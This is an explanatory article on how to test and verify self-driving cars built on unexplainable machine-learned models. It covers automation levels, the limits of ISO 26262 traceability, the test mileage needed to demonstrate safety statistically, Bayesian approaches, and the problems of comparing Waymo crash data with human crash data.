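# Testing and verifying self-driving cars whose models cannot be explained

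## What must be shown about a self-driving car, and why its software is hard to inspect

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that computers drive without human supervision. Software turns data from cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into steering, braking and acceleration. Such cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as a Google project in 2009, had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

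Anyone who wants to put a self-driving car on public roads has to show that its failure rate is low, usually in comparison with human drivers. The failure rate is the expected number of crashes, injuries or deaths per mile. Much of the car's software comes from machine learning, in which engineers adjust a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples, rather than writing out rules. Explaining why this makes a low failure rate so hard to show requires a few terms, most of them from the car industry.

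### Automated driving and driver assistance

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' association SAE International, provides the common vocabulary and sorts driving features into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both, while the person keeps watching the road and corrects mistakes. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, and SAE uses the term automated driving system, or ADS, only for these levels. A Level 3 system still needs a person who will take over on request. A Level 4 system handles its own emergencies, stopping the car safely if necessary, but works only within stated limits. A Level 5 system has no such limits. The levels don't cover automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only for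 a moment.

The levels describe who does which part of the driving, not how well they do it, so a Level 4 system that drives badly is still a Level 4 system. The burden of proof, however, changes with the level. In one SAE example, a driver notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. At Level 4, nobody in the car has that job. Remote staff can help in some situations. In another SAE example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras and identifies an empty bag. But the car has already stopped by then, and such help does little for a pedestrian who steps out two car lengths ahead.

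The stated limits are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one feature that covers traffic jams on freeways and another that covers a single neighbourhood in good weather. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, published by the law firm Sidley in March 2026, explains that a draft United Nations regulation would require manufacturers to set out the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the system will meet.

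A safety claim means little unless it specifies the environment it covers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was dependable on that rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

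### The ordinary route: write it down, trace it, test it

Car makers have an established way of showing that software is safe, which combines verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks that it does what people need in the real world. Validation is needed because a system can fully meet a bad specification.

Suppose cruise control must switch off when the driver touches the brake. Engineers write this as a requirement with a time limit, break it down into requirements for individual pieces of software, and write code for each piece. Then they test each piece alone, the pieces together, and finally the car. The industry calls this process the V model because diagrams of it run down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic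 systems in cars, builds on this model. An assessor can pick any hazard, trace it to the code that guards against it, and find the test that exercised that code.

This route has a weakness even for conventional software. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, complains that most assurance methods address the specification of the code, and few address whether the system is fit for its purpose. Still, the chain from hazard to requirement to code to test gives an assessor something concrete to check. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that it depends on the assumption that somebody can specify completely what each component should do.

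### Where pedestrian detection breaks the chain

The requirement for a learned pedestrian detector is easy to write at the top of the V, where "identify pedestrians" is good enough and the hazard behind it is obvious. It is harder one level down, where someone has to define a pedestrian precisely enough to check a program against the definition. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests replacing "pedestrian" with "person" to capture what the engineers had in mind. "Person" includes someone in a wheelchair, but it also includes the passenger of a parked car, and it gives no guidance on which patterns of pixels show a real person and which show a poster of one.

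Salay and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that rules can only partly define human categories, and that people also need examples. If so, it may be impossible, even in principle, to specify completely how to recognize a pedestrian. Engineers use machine learning for pedestrian detection because they cannot write the rules, and the lack of rules also prevents them from verifying the learned component in the ordinary way.

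*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) considers whether data could serve as the specification, with test data stating the requirements and training data stating the design, and finds both kinds of specification lacking. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the basic objection, which is that a specification covers every case that fits its terms, and there may be infinitely many, while a training set covers only the cases it contains, and nobody can guarantee that these represent the rest. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example of the hazard, in which a detector ignores a skateboarder because the skateboard moves faster than the walking pedestrians in its training data. The detector picked up the assumption that people move at walking pace from that data, though no engineer wrote it as a rule.

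Partial specifications do exist. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, so engineers can discard any taller "pedestrian" as a false detection. Such checks are useful, but this one would miss a postbox mistaken for a pedestrian, along with many other errors.

The chain also breaks at the code, because reviewers cannot find the part of a neural network that implements a given requirement. In a conventional program, they can point to the lines that do so. A neural network's code only multiplies and adds; its behaviour is in the weights, and no identifiable group of weights implements the requirement to detect a person pushing a pram. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and judged that about 40% do not apply to a learned component. A typical example is the rule against using one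 variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a trained network. Engineers can still test boundary values on any component whose inputs and outputs are accessible, and they can inject faults into a network by breaking its links. A walk-through, in which reviewers follow the program step by step, would need adapting because they learn little from a neural network's steps.

Their 2017 paper concerns the first edition of the standard. Newer standards cover more of these problems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, and ISO 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including whether data sets are diverse enough. Both set out what a developer should consider, but neither supplies the missing definition of a pedestrian.

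### Modular designs, end-to-end models and the ground between

How much of the software an engineer can interpret depends on how the developer has arranged the learned parts. In the traditional modular design, one subsystem detects objects, another predicts where they will go, another plans a path, and another turns the path into steering and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits this design with a clear objective for each module and failures that are relatively easy to interpret. After a near miss with a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on the list of detected objects. If she was, the fault lies in a later module. The detector itself may still be a network that nobody can explain, so modularity is more helpful for locating a failure than for explaining it.

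Modular systems lose information between modules. The planner may receive a list of bounding boxes that omits some hint in the original image. A team may also tune its detector for a score that has little to do with good driving. Waymo started with many specialised models, including one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and now describes that approach as unmaintainable at scale.

An end-to-end model is one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into controls. The purest form, used in early research systems, turns a camera image into a steering angle, and an engineer can read the image and the angle but nothing in between. Salay and colleagues see a deeper problem for the V model, because an end-to-end model has no separate units that can be developed and tested on their own. Parts of the trained network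 may seem to have distinct functions, but these arise from training, and a slightly different training set can rearrange them arbitrarily. In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs.

Part of the industry has instead chosen end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers. But the label alone does not show how opaque a system is. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded because many current end-to-end designs keep learned intermediate structure. The research system UniAD, for example, keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, and trains them together to improve the final plan.

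Waymo's design also belongs in this middle ground. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose training signal passes through all its components, which exchange learned embeddings, long lists of numbers with no agreed human meaning. The model also produces outputs that people can read, namely objects, their attributes and a map of the road. A company slide deck, *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), adds written rationales and predictions of what other road users will do. An engineer can check all of these outputs against the recorded scene, but they may not account for the chosen path, because the embeddings also carry information and the readable outputs may omit what determined the choice.

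Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. It calls this layer indispensable and says that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. Outsiders cannot check that claim, which rests on internal tests, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start. Waymo describes the layer as partly AI, so some of the difficulty of inspecting the driving software applies to it too.

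### Two difficulties, and how each makes the other worse

Dangerous failures are too rare to measure by counting them in test drives. Testing reveals the frequent faults early and developers fix them, which leaves many faults that each appear very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini show this effect in the test records of a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was about 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. At the 130th, it was about 70 times the expected wait. They also cite data on large programs in which roughly a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer with one test car would almost certainly never encounter a particular fault of this kind. A fleet of 5,000 cars in constant use would encounter it about once a year, and a program can contain many such faults. Statistical calculations show that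 measuring a low failure rate would take a very large number of test miles.

The model's opacity would remain a problem even if test driving took no time or money. A trained network contains no readable statement of the conditions under which it will fail to detect a person, so an engineer cannot rule those conditions out by reading it. Conventional software was never fully transparent either, and Littlewood and Strigini reached their pessimistic conclusions about software in general, well before self-driving taxis used neural networks. Learned components rule out much of the inspection that conventional software allowed.

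Rare failures and a model that cannot be explained would each be easier to deal with alone. If failures were common, nobody would need to understand the model to measure how often it fails. Someone can test a dictation program that gets one word in fifty wrong just by counting its mistakes. If engineers understood the model, the rarity of failures would matter less, because understanding a mechanism is what usually justifies generalising from a few tests. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, so no one tests it at every weight in between. The National Research Council attributes this to the continuity of physical phenomena, which lets engineers draw wide conclusions from a few sample points. Software lacks that continuity. Littlewood and Strigini write that its failures come from particular and unobvious combinations of events, rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.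 The National Research Council's remedy was to use analysis to fill the gap between the tests and the claim, but that analysis is hard to do when engineers cannot understand the model.

Suppose a test car fails to detect a skateboarder. If an engineer knows that the detector discards people who move faster than walking pace, she can predict trouble with runners and e-scooter riders and test for it right away. Without that explanation, she knows only that the car missed one skateboarder on one street in one light, and she has to wait for the car to encounter the other cases, which are rare.

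Updates also make safety harder to show. Littlewood and Strigini observe that after any repair the new version may contain a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without trouble. Retraining can reorganise a network internally even when its behaviour looks much the same, which Salay and colleagues say makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Deciding how many test miles from an earlier version still count as evidence for the new one therefore requires knowing what changed, which is difficult when the model is opaque.

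Developers and regulators have responded by collecting other kinds of evidence. They compare the crash records of driverless fleets with those of human drivers, and investigate single failures in detail. They stage dangerous situations in simulation and on test tracks, where they can repeat rare events as often as they need. Some prove mathematical properties of parts of the system, or use simpler safety rules to limit what the learned model can make the car do. Others try to produce explanations of the model's outputs and check whether they are true. A safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, then has to combine this evidence. Approval rules determine how much of the safety case a regulator will want to see.

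## How many test miles the statistics demand

The most direct evidence about a self-driving car is its record of crashes, injuries and deaths over the miles it has driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles that record would have to cover in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Their human benchmark was American road traffic in 2013, with 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so even this small death rate per mile meant 32,719 deaths that year.

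### Driving without a failure

The simplest test is to drive until the absence of deaths becomes convincing. Let R be the probability that a car at the human benchmark completes one mile without a death. If every mile carries the same risk and the miles are independent, the probability that this car completes n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The tester wants a run so long that a car no safer than the benchmark would probably not get through it. If she accepts a 5% chance of being fooled, her confidence level C is 95%, and she needs Rⁿ to equal 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the distance:

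n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0 and the logarithm of R is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so n is 275 million miles. A shortcut for rare events is to multiply the average distance between failures at the benchmark rate by three, which gives approximately the failure-free distance needed for 95% confidence. Human drivers average one death in about 92 million miles.

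The number of miles depends on the confidence level. The formula gives about 422 million miles at 99% confidence and about 64 million at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components.

The 95% means that a car no safer than the benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a particular car is safe. That probability also depends on what people had good reason to believe about the car before the test, which this formula does not include.

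The test can also fail cars that are safer than human drivers, because a single death ends it. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 26% chance of failing.

### Allowing for failures

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if some failures occur. For example, they calculated the miles needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. The random scatter in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so a more precise estimate requires more events. For deaths, this level of precision requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

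Another version is how many miles it takes to show that a car is better than human drivers. This brings in statistical power, the probability that a car that really is better passes the test. Let λ₀ be the human failure rate and λ₁ the car's true failure rate. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

n = λ₁ × [(z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. For a car whose death rate is 20% below the human rate, the formula gives 11 billion miles. Leaving out z₂ reduces the distance to 5 billion miles but also reduces the power to 50%, so a developer whose car truly is 20% safer would have an even chance of failing to show it. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

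To turn miles into years, Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet covers about 22 million miles a year.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures, at 95% confidence | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
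| Rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the benchmark, at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. This conclusion depends partly on the size of the fleet. In 2016 a fleet of 100 cars was larger than any known to exist, whereas Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. But they drove those miles after regulators had let them onto the road. A contributor to a mailing list of safety engineers, whose message Les quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, compares the problem to aviation. Statistics can show that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but it is hard to tell whether a new type will have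 a low rate when it comes up for certification.

### Where the power formula fails

The 11 billion miles apply to a car only 20% safer than human drivers. A bigger difference should be easier to detect. For a car 80% safer, with 0.218 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's power formula gives about 177 million miles.

The figure of 177 million miles cannot be right, because it is less than the 275 million miles needed even if nobody dies. A car with the human death rate has a 14% chance of driving 177 million miles without a death, so driving that far without one gives only 86% confidence.

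The error comes from the normal approximation, which replaces the lopsided distribution of a small count with a symmetrical bell curve. Kalra and Paddock state that the approximation needs an expected count above 30. Their 20% example meets this condition, with about 99 expected deaths. For the car that is 80% safer, the expected number of deaths in 177 million miles is 0.39, and a bell curve centred there puts much of its probability on negative numbers of deaths. At 80% power, the expected count drops below 30 once the improvement exceeds about 31%. Their published curves therefore give distances that are too short in the right-hand part, where the cars are much safer than people.

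The exact Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, avoids the problem. The tester decides in advance how many deaths the test will allow, then finds the distance at which a car at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of staying within that number. Allowing no deaths requires a distance in which human drivers would cause 3.00 deaths on average. The figure rises to 4.74 if the test allows one death, and to 6.30 if it allows two. Dividing by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives these distances:

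| Deaths allowed | Miles for 95% confidence | Chance that a car 80% safer than humans passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% |

Reaching 80% power thus takes 578 million miles, more than three times what the approximate formula gives. The formula also underestimates the miles needed for a car with half the human death rate. It gives 1.1 billion miles, while the exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion and allows 12 deaths.

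Even with these corrections, Kalra and Paddock's practical conclusion holds for their fleet, which would need 26 years to drive 578 million miles. But the corrections also show that proving safety does not always take the billions of miles in the table. Hundreds of millions can be enough if the car is far safer than human drivers.

The developer has to choose the number of allowed deaths before the test starts. Suppose a developer plans to allow none, sees one death, and then continues to 435 million miles under the one-death rule. A car no safer than human drivers now has two opportunities to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%, and each further extension raises it again.

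### The same argument in aviation

The calculation is older than self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made it at NASA for aircraft software. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one test system, or 114 years with 10,000 running at once.

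Such a strict requirement follows from the number of aircraft and how long they fly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system fails at a rate of once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also contains many such systems.

Road traffic demands less reliability than aviation. At 25 miles per hour, the American death rate is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours of driving. Butler and Finelli define "ultrareliability" as fewer than one failure per 10 million hours, so human drivers fall just short of it, and a car with a tenth of the human death rate would easily meet it. A large robotaxi fleet can therefore at least approach the necessary mileage, whereas nobody could test aircraft software for long enough. But safer cars need more test miles because their failures are rarer, which brings their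 developers closer to the problem aviation faces.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time t₀. Under their mathematical model of complete ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀ / (t + t₀). This is one half when t equals t₀, so 275 million miles without a death justify only even odds of another 275 million. To expect a long period without failure, someone must therefore either have already seen one just as long or start with strong beliefs about the program, and they insist that such beliefs need a scientific basis.

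Engineers have tried to reduce the testing burden by combining redundant systems. If three programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million runs, two of them should fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers would then only have to test for each program's one-in-a-million failure rate, not the much lower rate of the combined system. But this calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program each received a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

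The same caution applies to a car with separate camera and lidar detectors. Heavy rain can degrade both, and both may have the same gaps if engineers trained them on the same streets. To rely on the product of the two failure rates, engineers would have to measure how often the detectors fail together, which happens too rarely to measure. Butler and Finelli give an example in which testers could run a system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and still overestimate its reliability by a factor of several hundred.

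### What the formulas assume

All these distances depend on the assumption that each mile has the same probability of failure, independent of the other miles. Real failures can cluster. A detector that works poorly in low winter sun may fail several times in one week and then work well until the following winter. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the independence assumption by adding another unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. In road testing, 275 million miles on the same few routes would repeat much of the same evidence.

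The test miles must also resemble the miles the car will drive in service. A car might cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in dry weather and 10 in rain. If only 1% of its test miles are wet, its overall rate in the test is about 0.6, well below the human benchmark. In a city where it rains during 10% of the driving, the same car has a rate of 1.45, which is worse than human drivers. A failure-free bound calculated from the test miles would be correct for the test conditions but unreliable for that city. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) is one example of continuing research on this kind of mismatch.

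One proposal for reducing the mileage is to count crashes rather than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to the safety engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) points out that seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal when a computer drives. From Kalra and Paddock's graph, he estimates that a million miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human crash rate, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, adds that the cars must be driven in the same range of conditions as human drivers face, and with the same frequency.

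Crashes happen often enough to count, so they give much better statistics than deaths do. Bishop's million miles is still a minimum, enough only if the car never crashes during the test, and a good car will often fail such a test for the reasons already given. A more serious weakness is inferring death rates from crash rates. A car could avoid most of the minor collisions that dominate human crash statistics and still be more dangerous to pedestrians, whom its airbags don't protect. Crash counts support a claim about deaths only if crashes are about as likely to kill someone when the computer drives as when a person does, and that also needs evidence.

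The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treat it as known exactly, and they acknowledge that this makes their mileages too low. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Against the 1994 rate, the failure-free test would take only 173 million miles. Many injuries and crashes are never recorded, and including estimates of these raises the benchmarks from 77 to 103 injuries and from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. Motorcycles have a death rate about 20 times the overall figure, so excluding them makes the benchmark stricter.

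Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that companies have a commercial incentive to exploit this uncertainty. He warns that they can pick a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their own driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones. He also objects that a good average can hide risks the public will not accept, such as negligent driving or a shift of danger from one group of road users to another. More test miles would not settle this objection, because it concerns who gets hurt as well as how many.

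### Many rare hazards

The formulas treat the failure rate as one number, whatever causes the failures, but the causes matter once developers start to fix them. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that developers may be unable to make a car safe by repeatedly driving until it fails and fixing the fault. If the dangerous surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, there are a great many of them, each very rare, and together they carry too much risk to ignore.

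Suppose the cars in a fleet share 1,000 weaknesses, each of which causes one death per 100 billion miles. Together they cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. In 275 million miles, the fleet would have two or three deaths. If engineers found and completely repaired the weakness behind each one, they would remove about 0.3% of the risk. If a single weakness had caused all the deaths, the first repair would have removed all of that risk. With 1,000 weaknesses, about half would still not have caused a death after 70 billion miles.

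In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman compares the training data for a car with a million lottery tickets. The tickets almost certainly do not include the grand prize, so someone who learned about the lottery only from them would miss its most important outcome. He also explains that rare hazards are so numerous because many of them combine ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign and then proceed, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If the person holding the pole is a construction worker, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set includes people, poles and signs, but the combination determines what the car should do, and the number of combinations is practically unlimited.

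How bad this is depends on how well the car generalises. Koopman grants in the 2018 piece that engineers can work from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations. If the 1,000 weaknesses in the example belonged to 20 equal classes, and each repair covered a class, three repairs would remove 15% of the risk rather than 0.3%. A car that slows down for anything it does not recognise might handle many classes at once, but only if it detects that they are unfamiliar. Koopman points out that machine learning tends to be overconfident in such cases.

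Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, complain that people discuss this long tail without rigorously defining or analyzing it, a fair criticism of the whole debate. Test records cannot show the tail's shape because the hazards that would reveal it have not yet occurred. Koopman says developers need to catch only enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He bases his view that this is "easily a decade away" on his reading of robotaxi news, not on a measurement.

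### Adding what people knew before the test

The failure-free bound uses only the results of road tests, so it requires 275 million miles however carefully the car was engineered. Bayesian statistics can also include evidence from before those tests. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results.

The prior distribution is hard to choose. An assessor may have good reason to be 80% confident that a failure rate is below some value, but hardly anyone can justify a complete curve over all possible rates. Statisticians often choose a convenient curve and rely on the data to outweigh it, but data with few or no failures are too weak to do that. Even a prior that looks neutral makes strong assumptions. If a uniform prior is used, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 per mile as equally likely,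 then before the test begins the car has only about a one in 92 million chance of matching human drivers.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapted conservative Bayesian inference to driving, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method. The assessor supplies only a prior confidence, θ, that the failure rate is at most some engineering target, ε. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test, so the result holds whichever of them is true.

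For a test without failures, the worst distribution has a simple form. The favourable part of the belief, θ, goes entirely to the rate ε, the least safe value that still meets the target. The remaining doubt, 1 − θ, goes to a rate just above p, the limit that the developer wants to demonstrate. A car there fails the claim by the smallest possible margin, which makes it the hardest bad car to detect. A much more dangerous car would soon have a fatal crash and reveal itself. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives a confidence that the rate is at most p of at least

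θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the theorem of Zhao and colleagues with the number of failures set to zero. It applies only when p is greater than ε. Solving for n, with c as the confidence the assessor wants to reach, gives very nearly

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Suppose p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, ε is a tenth of that, and c is 95%. If θ is 0.5, the assessor starts with even odds and needs odds of 19 to 1. Over 300 million miles, a car at the target rate ε has a 72% chance of no deaths, while a car at the human rate has a 3.8% chance. The first probability is 19 times the second, so 300 million miles without a death are enough.

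| Prior confidence θ that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 524 million |
| 0.5 | 300 million |
| 0.9 | 76 million |

Zhao and colleagues use a target of one hundredth of the human rate and get 476 million miles for θ = 0.1 and 69 million for θ = 0.9. The formula reproduces both figures. This target is ten times stricter than the one in the table, but it reduces the required distance by less than 10% at θ = 0.9. The assessor's confidence in the target affects the distance far more than the target's strictness does.

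At a target of a tenth of the human rate, prior confidence θ must exceed about 56% before this method needs fewer miles than the 275 million of the classical test. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of confidence mean different things. At θ = 0.95, the formula requires no miles because the assessor was already 95% confident. The saving in miles is therefore justified only if there is a sound argument for θ, which has to come from simulation, verification and knowledge of the design. A company's past successes provide only limited support for θ. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion of a development method, and then sees it succeed n times out of n, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight earlier products, all known to have met the target.

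The method also cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, however many miles the car drives, because the prior statement does not specify how belief is spread below that value. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case distribution depends on what the assessor is calculating. The one that minimises confidence in a limit is generally not the one that maximises the expected failure rate, and mixing them up produces results that are too optimistic.

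With θ = 0.9 and the stricter target, a single death raises the distance the general theorem requires to support the human rate from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The exact Poisson test requires only 435 million miles after one death. The theorem requires so many more because it assumes the worst case the assessor's statement allows, in which the whole 90% belief refers to a nearly perfect car. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against that belief.

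The number of test miles required after a death depends on the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in a million billion miles, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a highway. Raising it a thousandfold, to a still very low one death in a trillion miles, cuts the requirement after one death from 1.6 billion to about 0.9 billion miles. An assessor who expects any deaths should therefore justify the floor as carefully as θ, although it makes no difference if no deaths have occurred.

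### Miles from an earlier version

Developers update their software while they test it. Koopman suggests that updates may come weekly, and that each one could invalidate earlier test experience. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would drive about 420,000 miles in a week, or 0.15% of the 275 million. If every update reset the count to zero, the fleet would never complete the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) nevertheless takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them, and that each version needs some road testing.

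A fatal crash makes the conflict worse. Developers would want to correct the cause, and Zhao and colleagues note that the redesign could make the data obsolete. Still counting the old miles would be risky because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do.

Some engineers have hoped to use reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the times between failures as developers remove faults, then extrapolate it to the current version. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. They extended the curve and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach aircraft standards, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing, which the model could not shorten.

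For cars, the obvious data for such a trend are disengagements, the occasions when a human safety driver takes over from the computer, which are far more common than crashes. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports and found the forecasts useful for planning tests, but they argue against using them to judge safety. Safety drivers sometimes take over without need and sometimes miss real danger. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall partly because drivers miss more problems. A downward trend over many versions also does not show that the latest update, the one passengers ride with, was an improvement.

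Zhao and colleagues propose a method between discarding the old version's miles and counting them in full. The assessor states a probability, φ, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose θ is 0.9, the target is one hundredth of the human rate, and the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence. If φ is 1, the same confidence applies to the new version, which needs no further miles. If φ is 0.99, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If φ is 0.8, it needs around 170 million, well over twice what the old version needed from scratch.

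That last result holds despite 80% confidence that the update did no harm, because the assessor has stated no confidence in the new version directly. She had 90% confidence that the old version met its target, but she knows only how the new one probably compares with it. In the worst case, the remaining 20% covers the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. More miles with the old version do not help rule this out, because a nearly perfect car would have produced the same clean record.

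At φ = 0.8, the formula requires the new version to drive at least 155 million miles without a death, no matter how many the old one has driven. At φ = 0.99, about 93 million miles without a death in the old version would be enough to extend the claim to the new version without any further driving. The difference between these two values of φ therefore matters more than the old car's entire record. A better average score on a test set is weak evidence for φ = 0.99, because the average may rise while the car becomes worse at something rare.

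## What crash records of driverless fleets show

Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have needed more than 12 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to safety data on the company's website. That is almost enough to support a claim about deaths and much more than a claim about injuries requires.

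Comparing the fleet with human drivers requires a count of crashes and a count of miles for each. The comparison is difficult because the two crash counts come from reporting systems with very different rules.

### Making the crash counts comparable

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles under a rule called the Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the rule covered any physical contact, so the reports include one about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of the collisions with other vehicles or objects that Waymo has reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

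State databases include crashes by human drivers only if the police know about them. Drivers typically have to report a crash that injures someone or causes more than $1,000 of damage, but many don't. NHTSA estimates that police never learn of 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. Comparing every driverless-car collision in the federal files, however minor, with police-reported human crashes would therefore make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

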